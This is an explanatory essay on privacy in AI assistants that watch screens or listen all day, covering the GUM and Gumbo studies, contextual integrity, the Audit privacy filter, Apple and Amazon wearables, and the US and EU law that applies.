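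The five people who tried Gumbo, the assistant built on the General User Model (GUM), had agreed to let it watch their screens. One was still uncomfortable that it made and saved inferences about sensitive topics. This participant had viewed the topics on the computer and discussed them with other people, so the complaint was mainly about what the system concluded and kept. Shaikh and colleagues report that participants marked other personal statements as correct, including that one was unhappy with their job and that another might feel stressed by unread emails. Two participants found such statements entertaining, one felt judged, and the one with the unread emails felt "validated". A designer therefore can't tell from a conclusion's content alone whether it will be unwelcome.

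In the email study, one participant said a statement was "not wrong per se" but found it "kind of weird seeing this in writing". GUM's statements were often blunt. For example, it inferred from a few food deliveries that someone valued convenience and was willing to pay for it. One Gumbo participant accepted that the system drew and used conclusions about their abilities, but wanted to hide those statements, even true ones, and see only the suggestions.

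Hidden beliefs are also harder to correct. Shaikh and colleagues leave open whether an assistant should show its beliefs as they are, soften them or hide them. They raise the option of showing the more personal ones only when the user seems receptive. Another option would be to keep them all on a page that the user can open but the assistant never mentions. Participants in both studies read the statements because the researchers asked them to, but many ordinary users might never open such a page.

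As in Lumière, the assistant estimates separately whether a guess is right and whether the person wants to hear it. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that Dana has an interview, but she would welcome a reminder on a shared screen only one time in twenty. The chance that the reminder is both correct and welcome is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. Even if more evidence made the assistant certain about the interview, that chance would rise only to 5%.

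### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* helps explain these complaints (*Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, 2004; *Privacy in Context*, 2010). Under this theory, someone misuses information when it flows against the norms of the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Five features describe a flow: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the condition on which it is shared, such as in confidence, which Nissenbaum calls the *transmission principle*.

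Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) describes signs at one gym that show how specific such norms can be. The gym forbids live streaming. Members may film their own exercises for themselves or a coach, but the gym asks them to make sure nobody else is in view. The camera and the room are the same in both cases, so the rules depend on who receives the picture and who appears in it, not on whether the gym counts as public or private.

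Cox also wore the watch in a café, and chatted with the barista before sitting down to write. We can describe what happened in Nissenbaum's terms:

| | The chat without a listening watch | The same chat with Siri Recap on | The barista's talk with other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About whom | The barista | The barista | The customers and people they know |
| What | How he got a video game cheaply | The same | Holiday plans, a drunken night, where a girlfriend's family lives |
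| Who receives it | Cox | Cox | Cox, who wasn't paying attention |
| On what condition | Small talk that nobody writes down | A written summary that Cox can look up | A written summary that Cox can look up |

In the chat with the barista, the watch changed only the condition. Cox would have heard about the game anyway, but the barista had no reason to expect a written note of it. With the other customers, the watch also changed who received the information, because the summary included personal details that Cox had not consciously heard.

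One difficulty is that norms change. Cox reports that some people now assume someone is recording them all the time. If everyone did, a watch that listened all day would no longer break anyone's expectations. Nissenbaum answers that we should also judge a new practice by whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Therapy depends on people speaking freely, so a listening watch could harm it even if everyone had grown used to such watches. The purpose of small talk in a café is much vaguer, so the theory gives less guidance there.

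The theory also fits inferences less neatly than it fits gossip or medical records, because nobody tells the assistant the conclusion. Dana shared her calendar with the assistant herself, and no entry mentions that she wants to leave. We can treat the conclusion as new information with its own norms, such as letting people tell their manager this kind of news themselves. But then someone has to check both the conclusion and the data behind it.

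### A filter that applies the theory

Shaikh and colleagues based GUM's privacy filter, called Audit, on Nissenbaum's theory. In their example, a computer science professor types a banking password:

1. The filter searches GUM's stored statements for ones that bear on the observation. It finds that the professor is careful with access credentials, has discussed privacy with students, and talks about money only with his spouse.
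2. A language model then answers five questions. Is the user disclosing anything new? (Yes.) What type of data is it? (Banking credentials and account information.) Who is it mainly about? (The user.) Who receives it? (An AI model.) Should the model receive it? (No.)
3. Because the last answer is no, the filter blocks the observation, and GUM makes no statement from it.

This design lets the rules differ from person to person without anyone filling in settings. But the filter needs a fair amount of information about someone to predict what they would rather keep private, and on the first day it has no stored statements to use. It also runs after another model has described the screen, so it can stop GUM from keeping something but can't prevent the system from processing it.

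To test the filter, the researchers asked the 18 people in the email study to skip any statement that violated their privacy preferences. They skipped 7 of the 180 statements from the full system, or about 4%. One participant skipped two and was surprised that GUM had named some of their friends. Another, the person whose phishing email had misled GUM, skipped three, so the complaint was partly about accuracy. One or two others skipped the remaining two, so three or four of the 18 objected to something. No statement repeated a card number, phone number or address.

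Participants also rated the model's account of what they had shared, and with whom, at 6.06 out of 7 for accuracy. These results are encouraging, but the researchers did not run GUM without the filter, so we can't tell how many objectionable statements the filter prevented. They also asked only the inbox owners, so the friends whom GUM named had no chance to object. The filter isn't designed to account for those friends' wishes, since it learns its norms from the user's behaviour.

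The Gumbo participant who was uneasy about sensitive inferences had discussed those topics with others, so the filter allowed GUM to save them. But people tell friends things they would not want in a searchable file. The participant suggested making the filter stricter than a person's behaviour implies and letting users inspect its decisions.

The filter checks observations rather than conclusions, so it may also let through harmless facts that add up to a sensitive one. Each of Dana's calendar entries looks ordinary, and only the three addresses together show that she is job hunting. A second check between GUM writing a statement and saving it could catch some of these cases.

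### What people would let an assistant hear

People's answers about always-listening devices depend partly on what they know about the devices. In *What's up with Privacy?* (2017), a survey about voice assistants, 19.6% of participants did not know that the device was always listening. When the researchers told them, about half became more concerned. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) reports that users often feared that they or someone else might overstep privacy boundaries with the device, but many of their examples were impossible on the devices of the time.

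In *Investigating Users' Preferences and Expectations for Always-Listening Voice Assistants* (2019), Tabassum and colleagues surveyed 178 people about assistants that act on conversation without a command. Participants were more willing to share a conversation if they did not find it sensitive, if they were comfortable with the service and thought it useful, and if they already owned a smart speaker. This suggests that people would rather decide case by case than give one answer for everything the device hears, but the device has to hear some of a conversation before it can tell that the conversation is sensitive.

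An assistant could ask permission each time before using something it overhears. Malkin, Wagner and Egelman tested this in *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (2022). They had 23 pairs of people hold conversations while a researcher secretly played a proactive assistant, which asked permission to use something just after hearing it. Most participants liked the idea of the assistant and wanted control over its actions and their data, but participants generally cared more about talking without interruption than about finer control over what it heard.

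So asking at the moment of use seems to work only if it happens rarely. It also doesn't address the complaint that the assistant should not have listened, because the request comes after the listening. And a useful request has to mention its subject, so if a smart speaker in the kitchen asks Dana, "May I use what you said about your interview?", everyone in the room learns about the interview.

People can forget about permission they gave only once, at the start. One Gumbo participant wondered at first whether to be careful about what they said, but stopped worrying after a day. Another never forgot that Gumbo was watching and found it "kind of scary" how much it understood about their work. A third said they would never have installed it without knowing and trusting the researcher. There were only five participants, but occasional reminders of what the assistant was collecting would have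 helped at least the one who stopped worrying.

People who share a home with a device may not get to choose its settings. *Privacy by Voice* (2026), a study of young Canadians, points out that young people can change the settings on their own devices but often have no authority over the household's shared ones. Whoever controls those devices may judge the risks differently.

### People who never chose the device

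The makers' descriptions of Siri Recap, Live Rewind and Bee show that they treat the wearer differently from everyone else. Live Rewind, a second Apple Watch feature, shows the wearer what someone has just said.

| | Siri Recap | Live Rewind | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the wearer gets a record | Through the day, at times and places the wearer sets | After a double press, for the last 15 seconds | Between one press of a button and the next |
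| What happens to the speech | The phone transcribes and condenses it, and Apple's servers summarise the result | The watch and phone turn it into text | The system processes it in real time and keeps no audio |
| What remains | A summary, which the wearer can set to delete itself within seven days | A snippet, which disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims | Summaries, for 14 days on the free plan and without limit on the paid one |
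| What people nearby notice | No signal | A chime, even in silent mode, and an animation on the screen | A green light |

Apple protects the wearer's data thoroughly. The watch handles sound in a sealed-off part of its chip, where neither apps nor the operating system can reach it. Apple says its servers don't store the text they summarise, and that the saved summaries are encrypted so only the wearer can open them. Siri Recap is designed to leave out financial data and some other sensitive details. In an interview for Tom's Guide's *People are freaking out about the new 'always-listening' Apple Watches*, the Apple executive Greg Joswiak argued that because no recording exists, nobody can hack it or hand it over.

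This helps the barista less. IBTimes UK's *Apple Watch Sparks Privacy Fears* points out that Live Rewind, which shows 15 seconds of speech, sounds a chime, while Siri Recap, which can listen all day, gives people nearby no notice. The chime comes too late for people to choose their words, because Live Rewind shows what they have already said. The watch tells its wearer when a scheduled session starts or stops, and Apple asks wearers using Siri Recap to consider the people around them when a conversation might be private.

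Apple says Siri Recap favours the wearer's own conversations over those of passers-by, using signals such as how long and how clearly people speak. Cox's test shows that this can fail. The café result may follow from the design, because Apple also says the feature summarises whichever conversation is most audible to the wearer. Cox was typing in silence, so the most audible conversation was the barista's. Summarising only conversations in which the wearer speaks would have left out the other customers and probably the therapy session, but it would also leave out lectures, which Apple wants to include.

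Bee's green light is a clearer signal, but Eadicicco notes that people rarely look at someone's wrist while talking to them. She found it awkward to ask permission to record, both at the game night and in a meeting with a colleague. According to Financial Express' *Amazon’s Bee wearables use AI to note down important pointers*, Amazon prompts wearers to ask permission, but nothing forces them to ask.

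Even people who notice a light may have no practical way to refuse. *AI wearables can listen and watch* (Shivam, 2026) gives the examples of a restaurant, an office and public transport, where walking away may be unrealistic. Dhananjay Yadav, whose company makes a similar device, argues in the article that consent should be separate for each purpose, because someone might agree to a transcript of a meeting but not to an analysis of their emotions. He also wants people nearby to be able to request the removal of their words without becoming customers. Such removal would be hard to combine with Apple's safeguards. Apple can't read the summaries and doesn't label speakers, so only Cox could find the barista's words and remove them.

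A device can also pass on the information it captures. Amazon's newer Bee models can turn items mentioned in conversation into product recommendations in the Bee app and on the Amazon homepage, according to TechRadar's *Amazon really wants AI listening wherever you go*. The wearer has to switch this on, and TechRadar's *Amazon wants you to wear an AI that remembers your conversations* adds that Amazon hasn't said every remark will lead to a recommendation. Still, a friend who mentions a bad back over dinner has not agreed to let a shop use that remark to choose what to advertise. In 2018, Apthorpe and colleagues surveyed 1,731 American adults about smart-home devices, describing each flow of information in Nissenbaum's terms. Respondents rated advertising use and indefinite storage among the least acceptable conditions.

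### What the law covers

Recording laws mostly address the complaint that a device should not have captured something. In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act generally lets people record conversations they take part in, so Cox's chat with the barista would be allowed. That permission doesn't cover the barista's conversations with other customers, because Cox wasn't part of them. But the Act protects spoken words only if the speakers can reasonably expect that nobody is intercepting them, and people talking across a café counter perhaps can't. A therapy session at home has a much stronger claim to protection. Interception also has to be intentional to violate the Act, and it is unclear whether leaving Siri Recap on all weekend would count.

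The Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, whether or not the device stores the sound.

Some states are stricter. California requires everyone's consent to record or eavesdrop on a confidential conversation with a device. But a conversation isn't confidential if the speakers could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. If listening watches become common enough, people may find it harder to argue that they expected privacy. Apple leaves it to wearers to follow local law, according to IBTimes UK.

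Data protection law also covers conclusions drawn about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a nearly identical definition in an older law included opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. By that reasoning, a stored statement that someone is unhappy with their job is personal data, whether or not it is true.

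The GDPR gives extra protection to data about sensitive subjects such as health, religion and sexual orientation. A company can generally process such data only under specific exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. In a 2022 case about the public declarations of Lithuanian officials, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection extends to information that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly, as the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation. So a company can't avoid the stricter rules just because its software inferred the fact.

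The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. But in *Ryneš* (2014), the court decided that a camera on a family home fell outside the equivalent exemption in the older law because it also filmed a public street. A watch that summarises strangers in a café might fall outside the exemption too, although it differs from a fixed camera that stores video. The exemption doesn't cover companies that provide the means of processing.

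Another EU law, the AI Act, bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. The ban would therefore not cover an assistant that detected stress in the wording of Dana's work emails, or one that detected it in her voice at home.

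California's privacy law also counts some inferences as personal information, if a business draws them to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological trends. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see such inferences even when the business generated them internally. That right would help Dana find out what a company had concluded about her, but it wouldn't stop a reminder from appearing in front of her manager. Once she has agreed to use an assistant, the law in both places barely addresses whether it should tell her something true at a bad moment.

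Siri Recap and Live Rewind will not be available in the EU at first. Apple gives no reason on its support page, and the new version of Siri will also be unavailable on iPhones and watches there, so we can't assume that privacy law is the cause.

### Processing on the device

Keeping data on the user's device limits who receives it. If the software runs on Dana's phone and sends nothing out, the company can't use her job search for advertising, a thief who breaks into its servers won't find it, and a court can't order the company to hand it over. Shaikh and colleagues recommend that people run a user model on their own computer or on infrastructure they control. In their studies, the models ran on the researchers' servers because the participants' computers could not run models that large. Siri Recap also runs partly on servers, though Apple says outside experts can verify that those servers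 store nothing.

But people sometimes worry about a recipient other than the company. Cox's partner was upset by a summary on Cox's own watch. Therapy is confidential from Apple and, perhaps more importantly, from the people one lives with. Encryption that lets only the wearer open the summary doesn't help if the wearer is the person who shouldn't see it. Similarly, Dana's manager can read a reminder on a shared screen no matter where the software produced it.

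Fortuna (2026) draws on experience extracting evidence from Apple devices to reach a similar view in *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*. Fortuna respects the engineering but thinks part of the problem can't be solved by any chip design. A summary that stays on a phone is still a written account of what someone said, and Apple lets wearers export it to other apps.

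Local processing also doesn't restrict what an assistant concludes. A model on Dana's phone can work out from the three addresses that she is job hunting, just as a model in a data centre can. The model on her phone may even have more data, because people share more with a system they consider safe. Shaikh and colleagues saw signs of this in the Gumbo study, where the two participants who wanted to keep using the system began suggesting ways to give it more data, despite their early worries about privacy.
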